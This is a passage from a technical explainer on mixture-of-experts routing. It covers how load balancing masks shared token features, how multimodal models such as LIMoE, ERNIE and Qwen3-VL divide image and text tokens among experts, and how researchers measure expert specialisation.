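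### Why balancing hides what tokens have in common

A proof by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offers a possible explanation for what Qiu and colleagues observed. They write the hidden state of each token *t* as

*h*ₜ = *μ* + *ξ*ₜ,

where *μ* is a component that all the tokens share and *ξ*ₜ is what distinguishes one token from another. The distinguishing parts average out to zero. The router multiplies both by its matrix *W*, so every token's logits include the same contribution, *Wμ*.

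When logits are small, softmax is nearly linear. An expert's probability is then about 1/*m* plus a term proportional to how far its logit lies above the average logit. If we average this over all the tokens, the *ξ*ₜ terms cancel and only the shared contribution remains:

*P*ᵢ ≈ 1/*m* + ((*Wμ*)ᵢ − average of *Wμ*)/*m*.

If *μ* adds 0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4 to the logits of four experts, their average probabilities are about 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. The load can be even only if *μ* adds the same amount to every expert's logit, which changes neither the selection nor the weights. In a perfectly balanced router, *μ* therefore has no effect on routing, and the choice of experts depends on the differences between tokens.

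The proof relies on several simplifications. It replaces the usual penalty with the squared distance between the average probabilities and an even split, which leaves out *f*ᵢ. It also assumes small logits and a router trained only for balance, whereas real routers are also trained to reduce prediction error. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick therefore expect real routers to reduce the shared component's influence without eliminating it.

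They found signs of this in GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with a balancing penalty. The hidden states of different tokens became more alike in deeper layers, but after layer 11 the router's outputs did not, because the router responded only weakly to the shared component. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which also had a penalty, showed a similar pattern, but Moonlight and Trinity Mini, which were balanced with biases, did not. This comparison is suggestive at best, since Moonlight and Trinity Mini also used a different optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters. In Trinity Mini, the hidden states also did not become more alike with depth, so the router had less of a shared component to suppress.

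Batch size matters because the shared component depends on the batch. All the tokens in a micro-batch of code share the feature of being code, so balancing trains the router to disregard the feature that could have sent code to particular experts. The next micro-batch may be all fiction, and the router then learns to disregard a different shared component. In a large mixed batch, the tokens share only what is common to nearly all text, so the router can still use the subject to choose experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick did not train models of their own to test this account, but it fits the result with randomly sampled tokens.

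### What this means for reading a routing log

The router chooses an expert based partly on the token's content and partly on pressure to spread tokens evenly across experts. Two nearly identical tokens may go to different experts because one expert was receiving too many tokens during training. A feature that many tokens share, such as their subject, may barely show up in the routing log even though the hidden states represent it clearly. So an auditor who finds no expert that specialises in a subject can't conclude that the model treats that subject like any other.

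One model may appear more specialised than another just because its developer balanced expert load over larger batches. In multimodal models, apparent specialisation also depends on whether the load had to be balanced separately for images and text. Qiu and colleagues did not test multimodal models, so the size of these effects in such models is an open question. Balancing may also give a single expert a mixture of unrelated topics, which makes its role harder to describe.

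With the bias method, an auditor can see some of the pressure for an even load by setting the biases to zero and repeating the selection for the same hidden states. This shows which tokens would have gone to other experts on their scores alone. The result is still not what the model would have done without balancing, because the experts and the router were trained with the biases in place. With a penalty, even this partial check is impossible, because training builds the pressure into *W*.

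## What goes wrong when images and text share one router?

Images supply most of the tokens in many multimodal models, so a balancing method that counts all tokens together mainly measures how evenly the router spreads image tokens. A router can score well and still send all the text to one overloaded expert. Developers can prevent this by balancing images and text separately or by reserving experts for each. Reserved experts can match shared ones in models trained on images and text together from the start, but they do serious damage when developers add vision to a finished text model.

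### How a balanced layer can drop half its text

A shared router can drop text tokens when image tokens outnumber them, a problem Google researchers ran into while building LIMoE, a model that matches pictures with captions. *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2022) describes a single Transformer trained on both, with 3 to 17 times as many image tokens as text tokens. Each token went to one expert, and each expert had a fixed capacity. The router could drop every text token and still bring a standard balancing loss to within 0.5% of its minimum by spreading the image tokens perfectly evenly across the experts.

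Suppose a layer has 16 experts with room for 100 tokens each, and a batch contains 1,400 image tokens and 200 text tokens. The router spreads the image tokens over 15 experts, about 93 each, and sends all the text to the sixteenth. That expert has to drop 100 text tokens, half of the total. The Switch Transformer's penalty barely registers this. If we take each expert's average probability *P*ᵢ to equal its share of tokens *f*ᵢ, the image experts have shares of 0.0583 and the text expert has 0.125, so

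*L* = 16 × (15 × 0.0583² + 0.125²) ≈ 1.07.

This is only about 7% above the minimum of 1. The same penalty calculated for the text tokens alone would be 16, the maximum, because one expert receives all of them.

Text tends to gather like this because the router scores each token only by its vector, and image and text tokens have different vectors. *Relax Within, Balance Across* (2026), a study of load balancing in vision-language models, found that the two kinds of token occupy different regions of the router's input space.

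Some newer systems, including the one Shukor and colleagues used, have no capacity limit and so never drop tokens. In such a system, the sixteenth expert would process all 200 text tokens. The other chips would have to wait for it, and that one expert would have to learn to handle every kind of text.

### LIMoE's two entropy losses

Mustafa and colleagues added two losses that they calculate separately for each modality. Both use entropy, which is low when a probability distribution concentrates on a few experts and high when it spreads over many:

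*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*ₑ log *p*ₑ, where the sum runs over the experts *e*.

For *n* tokens of one modality, let *p*(*x*) be the router's softmax output for token *x*, and let *p̄* be the average of these outputs over all *n* tokens. The losses are

local loss = (1/*n*) Σ *H*(*p*(*x*))

global loss = −*H*(*p̄*).

Minimising the two losses makes the router concentrate each token's routing probability on a few experts (the local loss) while spreading the modality's tokens across a variety of experts (the global loss).

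In a layer with four experts, the router might give every text token a probability of 0.97 for one expert and 0.01 for each of the others. Each token's distribution then has an entropy of 0.17, so the local loss is low. If the most probable expert is the same for all the tokens, the average distribution also has an entropy of 0.17. If each expert is the most probable one for a quarter of the tokens, the average is 0.25 for every expert and its entropy is 1.39, the maximum for four experts. The local loss is the same in both cases, but the global loss is lower in the second.

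The researchers developed this pair of losses in steps. With only the older balancing losses, separate experts formed for images and text, but the router kept changing which ones it used most, and it dropped a lot of text. Adding the local loss for text made the routing stable, but every text token in one layer then went to the same expert, number 11, so that layer dropped even more text. Adding the global loss spread the text over several experts, and the router then dropped few tokens.

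A plain global loss would push text towards an even spread over all the experts, which leaves less room for experts that specialise in images. Mustafa and colleagues therefore switch it off once the entropy reaches a threshold τ:

global loss = max(0, τ − *H*(*p̄*)).

If τ is log *S*, the router has to send text to at least *S* experts to bring the loss to zero. With *S* = 2 in the four-expert layer, τ is 0.69, so the penalty is 0.53 for the router that sends all text to one expert and zero for the router that spreads it evenly. In the experiments, the number of text experts closely followed *S*. Accuracy depended little on the exact value of *S* unless it was very low.

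*Relax Within, Balance Across* instead proposes calculating the ordinary Switch penalty separately for images and text, so that an excess of image tokens on an expert can't offset a shortage of text tokens there. The method also gives every image equal weight in the image penalty, because tokens from the same image resemble one another and large images have more tokens.

Separate penalties can discourage useful specialisation, though. In the 16-expert example, the router could send the images to 14 experts and the text to two. Every expert would get 100 tokens and none would have to drop any. The Switch penalty for text alone would still be 8, pushing text onto more experts, whereas LIMoE's global loss with *S* = 2 would be zero.

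### What the losses achieved, and what they left unexplained

Mustafa and colleagues tested LIMoE on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The model had to pick the category name that best matched each photograph, without any training on the task. LIMoE beat dense models that used the same computation per token by about 10 percentage points on average. The advantage shrank as the models grew, from 13.5 points in the smallest model to 5.1 in the largest that had a dense counterpart.

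LIMoE's biggest model, with 5.6 billion parameters in total and 675 million active, reached 84.1%. LiT, which has separate networks for images and text, scored 84.5% with about three times as many parameters per token. LIMoE's gains were smaller at finding the right picture for a caption, at only 1.3 to 2.6 points in the two largest models with dense counterparts.

The team trained smaller models with 121 combinations of old and new losses to find out which ones mattered. The best model scored 56.2% on ImageNet and used both the local and global losses for text. Without the local text loss, the best score was 53.3%, and without the global text loss it was 54.3%. Including the local loss for images lowered the best score to 53.5%. The global loss for images was nearly always inactive, because images spread over most of the experts anyway.

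These results suggested that the new losses simply compensate for the shortage of text. To check, the researchers varied the image patch size, which changes the number of image tokens without changing the pictures, and kept captions at 16 tokens.

| Image tokens per picture | Image tokens per text token | Accuracy with older losses | Accuracy with entropy losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 26.8% | 40.7% |
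| 49 | 3 | 29.9% | 50.5% |
| 196 | 12 | 17.5% | 57.2% |
| 324 | 20 | 40.8% | 58.1% |

The entropy losses helped a lot even with equal numbers of image and text tokens, so imbalance can't be the whole explanation. Scores with the older losses also jump around instead of falling steadily as the share of image tokens grows, which looks more like unstable training than a shortage of text. Mustafa and colleagues concede that they don't fully understand how images and text interfere with each other in the router.

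The order in which tokens filled an expert mattered just as much. LIMoE gave each expert's limited places to the tokens with the highest router probabilities. Filling the places in random order instead lowered accuracy from about 57% to 38%, and placing image tokens first lowered it to 18%. In a run that placed text tokens first, accuracy was 0.1%, which is what random guessing among 1,000 categories would give.

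Balancing over small groups of tokens also did more harm than it does with images alone. Accuracy was 56.7% when each chip routed its usual 27,136 tokens together. It fell to 47.4% when they were split into eight groups of 3,392, and to 23.8% with 32 groups. Earlier image-only models had trained stably with groups of 400 tokens. A small group can easily contain too few examples of one modality to spread over the experts, much as a micro-batch in a text model can contain only code.

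Experts can also overflow after training. A router that has learned to balance mixed batches sends a batch of captions to only some of its experts, which overflow while the rest are idle. To test LIMoE on captions and images separately, the team had to raise each expert's capacity to 16 times an even share of the tokens.

### One shared pool or reserved experts?

LIMoE uses modality-agnostic routing, in which any expert may receive any token and the router learns how to divide the tokens among experts. In modality-aware routing, a rule or a training penalty ties experts to kinds of input. Zheng and colleagues describe a range of designs between the two extremes. VLMo has separate feed-forward networks for images and text. MoMa reserves a pool of experts for each modality and lets the router choose freely within the pool. EVE separates the modalities strictly in early layers and more loosely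 in later ones. In these models, images and text share attention layers, so they can exchange information even when their experts are fully separate.

Mustafa and colleagues compared three designs with 32 experts per layer. The second accuracy column shows results after the model learned each ImageNet category from ten labelled examples.

| Design | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with ten examples |
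|---|---|---|
| One router, shared experts | 56.9% | 50.5% |
| Separate routers, shared experts | 56.8% | 50.5% |
| Separate routers and experts (5 for text, 27 for images) | 56.8% | 50.1% |

Giving images and text separate experts produced practically the same results as a shared pool. Training was more stable and didn't need the entropy losses, because neither modality could crowd out the other. The researchers still preferred a shared pool, since dividing the experts by hand becomes awkward with dozens of modalities and tasks.

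Shukor and colleagues got a more one-sided result with models that generate text. They trained early-fusion models from scratch, mostly on captioned images and on web documents that mix text and pictures. The modality-agnostic version had eight experts per layer and a balancing penalty with a weight of 0.01. The modality-aware version sent image tokens to an image network and text tokens to a text network. The agnostic version predicted both captions and mixed documents significantly better across a range of model sizes and amounts of training data. The paper plots the gap but doesn't give a number for it.

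Some of the shared pool's advantage in this comparison probably comes from its extra parameters rather than from routing. As Shukor and colleagues describe it, the modality-aware version had one network for images and one for text in each layer, while the shared pool had eight networks. Both versions ran one network per token, but the shared pool had many more parameters. LIMoE's comparison kept the number of experts equal and found no difference, though it used small models and a simpler task.

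### Baidu tried both

Reserved experts are also used in large released models. According to its model card, Baidu's *ERNIE 4.5 VL 28B A3B* combines different kinds of experts with what the developers call modality-isolated routing. With this design and two added training penalties, they aimed to train on images and text together without either hindering the other. Baidu's 424-billion-parameter *ERNIE-4.5-VL-424B-A47B-Base* has the same basic design.

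Baidu abandoned the separation in its next generation, ERNIE 5.0, which processes text, images, video and audio in one pool of experts and activates less than 3% of the model for any token. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) argues that sharing lets knowledge carry over from one modality to another, and that experts specialise usefully on their own. Sharing also means the developers don't have to decide how many experts each modality should have, which is harder with four modalities than with two. They keep the load even with the bias method instead of a penalty.

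Baidu's change of approach is evidence of what an experienced developer came to prefer. It is weaker evidence about routing, because ERNIE 5.0 also generates images and audio and had a different training process from its predecessors.

### Adding vision to a text model

Many multimodal models start from a text model whose experts already specialise in different parts of language processing. Training on images can overwrite some of what those experts learned. Developers often limit the damage by mixing text into the new training data, about 20% in some models. Two groups of researchers linked to the Chinese car maker Li Auto instead tried to protect language ability through the router. They used training penalties that encourage the router to send images and text to different experts, without fixing the split in advance.

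The earlier method comes from Xia, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *SMAR*. For each modality, they multiply every expert's share of the selections by its average weight, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. This gives an image distribution *v* and a text distribution *t*. The distance between them is the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence:

*d* = ½ Σ (*v*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ) log(*v*ᵢ/*t*ᵢ).

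The distance *d* is zero when images and text use the experts identically, and it grows without limit as they approach complete separation. The penalty keeps *d* within a band, which was 1.5 to 2.0 in the main experiment. Outside the band, the penalty equals the gap between *d* and the nearer limit. Suppose there are four experts, and images have shares of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, while text has shares of 0.05, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.45. Then *d* is 1.76, so there is no penalty. If both modalities had the same distribution, *d* would be zero and the penalty would be 1.5. The method therefore encourages most experts to lean towards one modality but still allows some sharing.

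Xia and colleagues added vision to Mixtral 8×7B, a text model with eight experts per layer, using training data that was only 2.5% pure text. On six language tests, the version trained with SMAR kept 86.6% of the original model's average score, compared with 82.8% with an ordinary balancing penalty and 81.6% with neither. All three versions scored about the same on image tasks.

Almost all of this gain came from one test, MBPP, which asks for short Python programs. The original model scored 49.0 on it, SMAR 28.4, and the version with ordinary balancing 14.8. The averages over the other five tests barely differed, at 90.7% for SMAR, 90.3% for ordinary balancing and 90.2% for neither. Xia and colleagues suggest that SMAR helped the model follow instructions about code format, which is a narrower benefit than the headline figure implies.

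SMAR also conflicts with load balancing. With a band of 1.0 to 1.5, adding the usual balancing penalty lowered the MBPP score from 36.4 to 18.8, and the final version of SMAR omits it. But a penalty on *d* alone doesn't keep the load even. When the researchers set the band very low, at 0.1 to 0.5, most layers sent nearly all their tokens to one expert.

### A softer measure of modality

In *Soft Modality-Guided Expert Specialization in MoE-VLMs*, Bo, Li and colleagues (2026) object to treating a token as purely image or purely text throughout the model. By the later layers, a text token's vector may have come to contain mostly visual information through attention. Their method, SMoES, scores how much text and how much image information each token contains, and updates the scores at every layer.

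One way to calculate the score uses the attention weights. Suppose all text tokens still have their original text score of 1 and all image tokens their original score of 0. If a text token places 60% of its attention on image tokens and 40% on text tokens, the information it takes in has a text score of 0.4. If this information and the token's existing vector are equally large, the token's new score is the average of 0.4 and 1, or 0.7. A second method instead estimates the score from how closely a token's vector matches the typical image and text vectors in that layer.

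SMoES then sorts the experts by how much text they have been processing and divides them into eight equal groups, or bins. A training term rewards mutual information between the score and the bin:

*I* = Σ *P*(*m*, *b*) log [*P*(*m*, *b*) / (*P*(*m*)*P*(*b*))],

where *m* is the modality, *b* is the bin, and *P* is calculated from the router's probabilities. The value is zero if knowing the bin reveals nothing about the modality, and it rises as the bins specialise. SMoES balances the load within each bin and not across all the experts, so balancing no longer works against separation as it does in SMAR.

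Bo and colleagues added vision to four text models and tested them on ten multimodal and six language-only tasks. The table shows changes relative to a baseline with ordinary modality-agnostic routing and the same training data.

| Method | Multimodal tasks | Language-only tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Every expert reserved for images or text | −4.4% | −22.2% |
| Some experts reserved, others shared | −3.1% | −17.4% |
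| SMAR | −1.0% | −15.1% |
| SMoES | +0.9% | +4.2% |

The large losses in the first row arise mostly because these models began as text models, whose experts had all learned to process text. When half of the experts are reserved for images, text can no longer use that half. In the version based on DeepSeekMoE, a text model with 64 routed experts per layer, an even split lowered performance on language tasks by 26.2%. Reserving only 16 experts for images reduced the loss to 14.5%. A model trained with reserved experts from the beginning would not have this problem, so these figures are weak evidence about designs like ERNIE 4.5.

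SMAR's loss of 15.1% seems to contradict Xia and colleagues' results. Bo and colleagues attribute the loss to the models' many small experts, whereas Xia and colleagues designed SMAR for models with at most eight larger ones. Turning off load balancing is also riskier with dozens of experts.

In the DeepSeekMoE version of SMoES, dividing the experts into bins and balancing within them improved the overall score by 1.7%. Adding a reward for specialisation raised the gain to 3.5%, so roughly half of the benefit came from changing how the model balanced its experts.

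More separation did not always improve performance. Bo and colleagues measured separation with an index that is 0 when each expert receives equal shares of the image and text tokens and 1 when every expert handles only one modality. The attention-based scores led to an index of 0.49 and the 3.5% gain. Giving each token a fixed label instead raised the index to 0.90, but the overall score was 0.3% below that of ordinary routing.

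Whether or not it improves accuracy, separation lets developers put experts that handle similar tokens on the same chip. In a test with two chips, SMoES reduced the share of image tokens that had to move between chips from 97.7% to 15.0%. As a result, the model processed about 12% more tokens per second.

### Does forced specialisation survive further training?

SMAR and SMoES keep pushing experts to specialise while the model learns from images and text together. Ticinovic and Han (2026), in *Expert Collapse and Compositional Failure in Simple Multimodal MoE*, tested what happens when that push stops. They built a small model with one vision expert and one text expert, and forced each to specialise by training on one modality at a time. Then they fine-tuned the model on multimodal data with the standard loss.

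After the first step, the experts' representations distinguished whole objects, such as cars, but did not reliably connect them with attributes such as colour. Fine-tuning then overwrote this structure and left the model's representations grouped only by modality, so a picture of a car was close to other pictures rather than to the word "car". Ticinovic and Han trace this to expert collapse within individual layers.

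Results from a model with two experts can't establish how a model with thousands would behave. Collapse is also especially severe with two experts, because losing one leaves only one to route to. Still, the experiment gives developers a reason to recheck specialisation after each stage of training, particularly if they created it with a temporary training scheme rather than a permanent rule.

### The case for each side

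The best argument for reserving experts for each modality is reliability. A fixed rule guarantees capacity for text however many images arrive, and later training cannot remove that guarantee. But developers must guess how much capacity each modality needs, and their guess may suit some layers and not others. Reserving experts can also separate inputs that require the same knowledge. For example, a photographed page of text would go only to the image experts, even if the text experts could process its content better.

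A shared pool lets training settle these questions, and it is the safer choice for a developer who starts from a text model. The case for it is less clear when a model is trained from scratch. LIMoE's comparison was fair but small. Shukor and colleagues ran a larger one, but they gave the shared pool more experts. A better test would train large models from scratch and give the shared and reserved designs the same number of experts.

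Soft penalties offer a compromise, but their measured gains on image tasks are around 1%, and the same penalty can help one model and harm another. Their benefit also depends on how much the router already separates images and text without them, which can be considerable. Ge and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 both route images and text in sharply different ways.

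## What do experts in multimodal models specialise in?

Experts in trained multimodal models specialise most clearly by modality. In Qwen3-VL, hundreds of experts process almost nothing but image tokens. Among images, pictures of related things tend to go to overlapping sets of experts, and some experts run more often on medical images or mathematical diagrams. Most of this evidence comes from counting how often the router selects an expert for each kind of input, which doesn't establish whether the model needs those experts to handle that input.

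### Image experts and text experts

Marsili and colleagues measured specialisation by modality in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, Kimi-VL-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. They ran 3,840 image tokens and 3,840 text tokens through each model and recorded every selection. An expert's affinity for text is then

text share = text selections / (text selections + image selections).

In each layer of Qwen3-VL, the 3,840 tokens from each modality produce 30,720 expert selections, an average of 240 per expert. An expert with 290 image selections and 10 text selections would have a text share of 3.3%.

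The measure works only if both modalities count equally. Ge and colleagues used prompts with 18 image tokens for every text token. On such prompts, an expert that was equally likely to process either kind would have a raw text share of 1/19, or about 5%, and would look like an image specialist. In their tests, 60% of Qwen3-VL's experts had raw text shares below 5%. Ge and colleagues therefore calculate a balanced share, which compares the fraction of all text selections that go to an expert with the fraction of all image selections that do.

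Without specialisation, most experts would get about 50% of their selections from text. Marsili and colleagues found two peaks in Qwen3-VL, with 462 experts getting 0 to 5% of their selections from text and 433 getting 60 to 65%. A statistical test ruled out a single peak, and changing the image resolution had little effect on which modality each expert favoured. Experts in the first peak are more specialised, as they hardly ever process text, while those in the second still get more than a third of their selections from images.

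It is debatable whether the second group should count as text experts. *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study of models trained from scratch on text, images and video, scores each expert as

(text rate − image rate) / (text rate + image rate),

where each rate is the fraction of that modality's selections that go to the expert. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), an expert counts as a text expert only if its score is above 0.5, which corresponds to a text share of more than 75%. By that standard, the 433 experts in Qwen3-VL's second peak are multimodal.

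Image tokens may simply spread more widely than text tokens. In a model with 128 experts per layer, *DecoMoE* (2026) found that image tokens gave substantial routing weight to nearly all of them, while text tokens generally needed only 50 to 80. The experts that text tokens rarely use then process only image tokens.

Gemma 4 also has two peaks, but in Kimi-VL most experts have no strong preference. Marsili and colleagues suggest that this is because Kimi-VL has only 64 experts per layer, half as many as the other two models. With fewer experts, each has to cover a wider range of inputs. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training otherwise identical models with different numbers of experts.

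Kimi-VL does have some image experts, as the balanced shares from Ge and colleagues show.

| Model | Experts | Text share of 5% or less | Text share of 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 6,144 | 983 (16.0%) | 89 (1.4%) |
| Kimi-VL | 1,664 | 208 (12.5%) | 9 (0.5%) |
| Gemma 4 | 3,840 | 292 (7.6%) | 521 (13.6%) |

The count of 983 for Qwen3-VL is more than twice the 462 that Marsili and colleagues found in the same band. The two groups used different images and texts, and a narrower sample of text makes more experts appear to process only images. A count of "image experts" therefore depends on the test inputs as well as the model.

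Load balancing can also create image experts. Kimi-VL uses biases to balance its load. Ge and colleagues set these biases to zero in the trained model, and the number of image experts fell from 144 to 53 under a stricter definition, which counts only experts used at least ten times as much by images as by text. The eight experts per layer that image tokens used most took 54% of image selections, up from 27%. The biases had been pushing image tokens onto experts that text rarely used. The model's test scores barely changed, so most of Kimi-VL's image experts seem to be a by-product of keeping the load even.

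Which modality has more specialist experts varies between models. Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL have more image specialists than text specialists, while Gemma 4 and the main model of *Beyond Language Modeling*, which has 256 experts per layer, have more text specialists.

Ge and colleagues also tested whether image experts respond to depicted shapes in any format, by giving the models pictures drawn with text characters. These drawings were routed to the image experts much more often than captions of the same objects. But shuffling the characters within each line, which made the drawings unrecognisable, barely changed the routing, so the experts were responding to strings of characters that don't form language rather than to the shapes.

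### Comparing two sets of routes

The text share describes one expert at a time. To compare how two kinds of input use a whole layer, researchers often use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of image selections that go to expert *i*, *q*ᵢ the share of text selections, and *a*ᵢ the average of the two. The divergence is

JS = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ).

It is 0 bits when images and text use the experts identically and 1 bit when they have no experts in common.

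Suppose a layer's four experts receive 45%, 45%, 5% and 5% of image selections and 5%, 5%, 45% and 45% of text selections. Every *a*ᵢ is 0.25, and each half of the formula contributes about 0.27, so the divergence is 0.53 bits. Ge and colleagues measured 0.2 to 0.5 bits between images and text in every layer of all three models. The divergence between the intact and shuffled character drawings was only 0.011 to 0.014 bits.

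### Input type matters more than task

Cui, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MoEMB*, found little sign that their model's experts specialise by task, with some for answering questions and others for finding matching pictures. The model, built from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, is an embedding model, which turns a text, photo, video or document page into a single vector for use in search.

Cui and colleagues used a Jensen-Shannon measure to compare routes across ten categories of input, with 16 samples from each. Changing the task while keeping the input type the same hardly affected the routes, while changing the input type affected them about three times as much. Photos and videos used many of the same experts, but document pages and text each had more distinct routes.

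In the model in *Beyond Language Modeling*, image captioning and image generation share experts. The experts that often processed image tokens during captioning also often did so during generation, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer.

The separation by modality fades with depth. In the early layers of the embedding model, most of the experts in use mainly processed either visual input or text. In later layers, different kinds of input increasingly went to the same experts, but they separated again in the last layer, which produces the search vector. *Beyond Language Modeling* reports a partly similar pattern, with text experts dominating the early layers and more vision and multimodal experts in later ones. One likely reason is that attention has mixed more image and text information by then.

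Cui and colleagues say the division by modality emerged while they trained the embedding model. However, their best version kept Qwen3.5's routers frozen, so much of the division may come from the original model.

### Subjects

To test for specialisation by subject, Marsili and colleagues examined the token vectors that the router receives. For each token, they found the *k* tokens with the closest vectors and calculated the fraction that shared its label. For example, if the label is the source dataset and 7 of a token's 10 nearest neighbours come from the same dataset as the token, the fraction is 0.7. The nearest-neighbour purity is the average of this fraction over all tokens.

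The researchers labelled the same tokens in several ways, each with 12 equal-sized categories, so random neighbours would give a purity of about 0.08. They labelled image tokens by source dataset, average colour and position in the picture, and text tokens by source dataset and part of speech, such as noun or verb. The datasets covered subjects such as flowers, tissue samples, geometry and law.

Across layers in both Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, image tokens grouped best by dataset, far better than by colour or position, and text tokens grouped best by part of speech. When three broad subjects replaced the datasets as labels (medicine, mathematics and remote sensing, meaning satellite and aerial pictures), image tokens still grouped best by subject, but part of speech was only narrowly ahead for text tokens.

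The purity test is weaker evidence of expert specialisation than it may seem. Datasets differ in visual style as well as subject, and colour and position capture only part of that style. The test excludes only the token itself from its neighbours, so other patches of the same picture can count as matches. Most importantly, the test measures only the router's input. It shows that information about the subject is available to the router, but not how much the router uses it, since balancing can suppress the influence of shared features.

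### Objects

Another test by Marsili and colleagues does use the router's choices. They took 100 pictures from each of the 200 categories in TinyImageNet, a standard set of small photographs. They counted an expert as active for a picture if it processed a minimum number of the picture's tokens, and they tried minimums from 3 to 16. Each category's set consisted of the experts that were active for at least 60% of its pictures.

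They then compared the sets for all 19,900 pairs of categories. The overlap between two sets is the number of experts in both divided by the number in at least one. If two categories have 20 experts each and share 15, the overlap is 15/25, or 0.6. Some categories overlap a lot with nearly everything, so the researchers took each pair's overlap, subtracted the pair's average overlap with all the other categories, and divided the result by the standard deviation across pairs. If the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the pair with an overlap of 0.6 scores 2.

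Categories that were further apart in meaning, according to a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts, tended to share fewer experts. The correlation between distance in meaning and overlap in experts was −0.38 in Qwen3-VL, −0.35 in Kimi-VL and −0.34 in Gemma 4. These correlations are modest; in Qwen3-VL, distance accounts for about 14% of the variation in overlap.

Related objects also tend to look alike, which could explain some of the overlap in the experts they use. Marsili and colleagues answer that jellyfish and sea slugs share many experts despite looking quite different, as do tabby cats and golden retrievers. These examples help their case, but a stronger test would measure visual similarity for every pair and check whether similarity in meaning still predicts the overlap after controlling for it.

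### Reading an expert's speciality from its router weights

All these methods need sample inputs, but Marsili and colleagues also developed ExpertLens, which estimates what an expert specialises in from the model's parameters alone. The router's matrix has a row for each expert, and the router favours experts whose rows match a token's vector. Each row therefore roughly describes the inputs its expert receives.

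To put the description into words, ExpertLens uses the model's output matrix *U*, which normally converts the final vector into a score for every word or word piece in the vocabulary. Multiplying *U* by an expert's row *w* gives

*z* = *Uw*,

and the ten highest values in *z* identify the ten vocabulary items closest to that row. Qwen3-VL then judges whether each one relates to a given subject. The expert's score is the fraction that do, and ExpertLens selects experts with a score of at least 0.9. The method assumes that a direction in the middle of the model means roughly the same as it does at the output.

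In layer 18 of Qwen3-VL, ExpertLens identified 23 medical, 44 mathematical and 34 remote-sensing experts. Marsili and colleagues checked these labels on six datasets. Each group generally ran most often on the datasets that matched its label, though the match was weaker for the mathematical experts on text. Results in other layers were broadly similar.

The labels are noisy, however. Over the whole model, ExpertLens selected 2,768 experts for mathematics, 45% of the total, compared with 1,103 for medicine and 1,290 for remote sensing. The mathematics share seems implausibly high for a general-purpose model. The judging model was instructed to count digits and mathematical symbols, so an expert that mostly handles numbers in any context could qualify. The researchers also found word fragments such as "ly" and "ness" labelled as medical.

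### Does training only the selected experts work?

Marsili and colleagues used the labels to fine-tune Qwen3-VL on mathematics, then medicine, then remote sensing. In each stage they trained only the selected experts. This updated 21.7% to 47.0% of the model's parameters and was on average four times as fast as full fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on each subject at the end of its stage.

| Experts trained | Mathematics | Medicine | Remote sensing |
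|---|---|---|---|
| All (full fine-tuning) | 63.8% | 53.6% | 51.6% |
| Selected by ExpertLens | 64.6% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| Same number, chosen at random | 60.8% | 52.0% | 51.3% |

Training the experts that ExpertLens selected worked as well as full fine-tuning and better than training randomly selected experts, most clearly in mathematics. But in another comparison, experts chosen at random from those ExpertLens had not selected did as well as the ExpertLens experts in mathematics, though worse in the other two subjects. If the labels had identified the model's mathematical ability, training the leftover experts should have been the worst choice for mathematics.

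The researchers also trained the routers, parts of the attention layers and the output matrix. In a separate comparison, training the selected experts alone gave 52.2% in mathematics, adding the routers raised this to 63.4%, and adding the other parts brought it to 66.1%. Even so, routing changed little. After all three stages, the sets of eight experts that the routers selected still overlapped with the original sets by 90% on average.

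The experiment is good evidence that developers can adapt this model by training a fraction of its experts, but much weaker evidence that the selected experts store the model's knowledge of a subject.

### What counting selections leaves out

*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) points out that counting how often the router selects each expert ignores the weight it gives them, so an expert with 5% of the weight counts as much as one with 40%. Adding up the weights instead would fix this, but it still wouldn't show what the expert does to the token.

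*Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) ranks experts by how much a layer's output changes when each one is removed, separately for text and image tokens. In some layers the two rankings were practically unrelated, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.05. Specialisation by modality should not be credited with this whole gap, because the rankings for image tokens also had almost no correlation between a set of captioned pictures and a set of charts. For text tokens, the correlation between the same two datasets was about 0.5. Either different images depend on different experts or the measure is unreliable for images.

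Router statistics are a usable guide to which experts to keep when shrinking a model, but here too, taking the experts' outputs into account works slightly better. Cui and colleagues removed half of the experts from their embedding model, which had scored 70.3. The score fell to 68.7 when they kept the experts with the highest average router probability, and to 69.5 when they used a method that also considered the size of each expert's output.

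*What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of expert in text-only models. The router selects domain experts often and confidently for a particular subject, while driver experts are those whose routing scores strongly affect the model's output when altered. The two groups can overlap. On a test of recognising emotions in dialogue, reducing the influence of domain experts lowered DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy from 60.8% to 55.6%, and doing the same to driver experts lowered it to 51.5%. In Mixtral, the domain experts mattered slightly more.

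Removal tests in multimodal models show that how often an expert is used can be a poor guide to how much the model depends on it. Ge and colleagues removed the 462 experts with the lowest text shares in Qwen3-VL, matching the number in the first peak, and no test score changed by more than two points. They also took the 16 experts in each layer that image tokens used most and divided them into 344 that text hardly used and 424 that text also used. The first group handled 16.5% of image selections and the second 17.7%, but removing the first lowered accuracy on eight image tests by an average of 0.7 points, while removing the second lowered it by 31.5. An auditor who ranked experts by how many image tokens they process would have seen almost no difference between the two groups.

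## Does each expert have one describable job?

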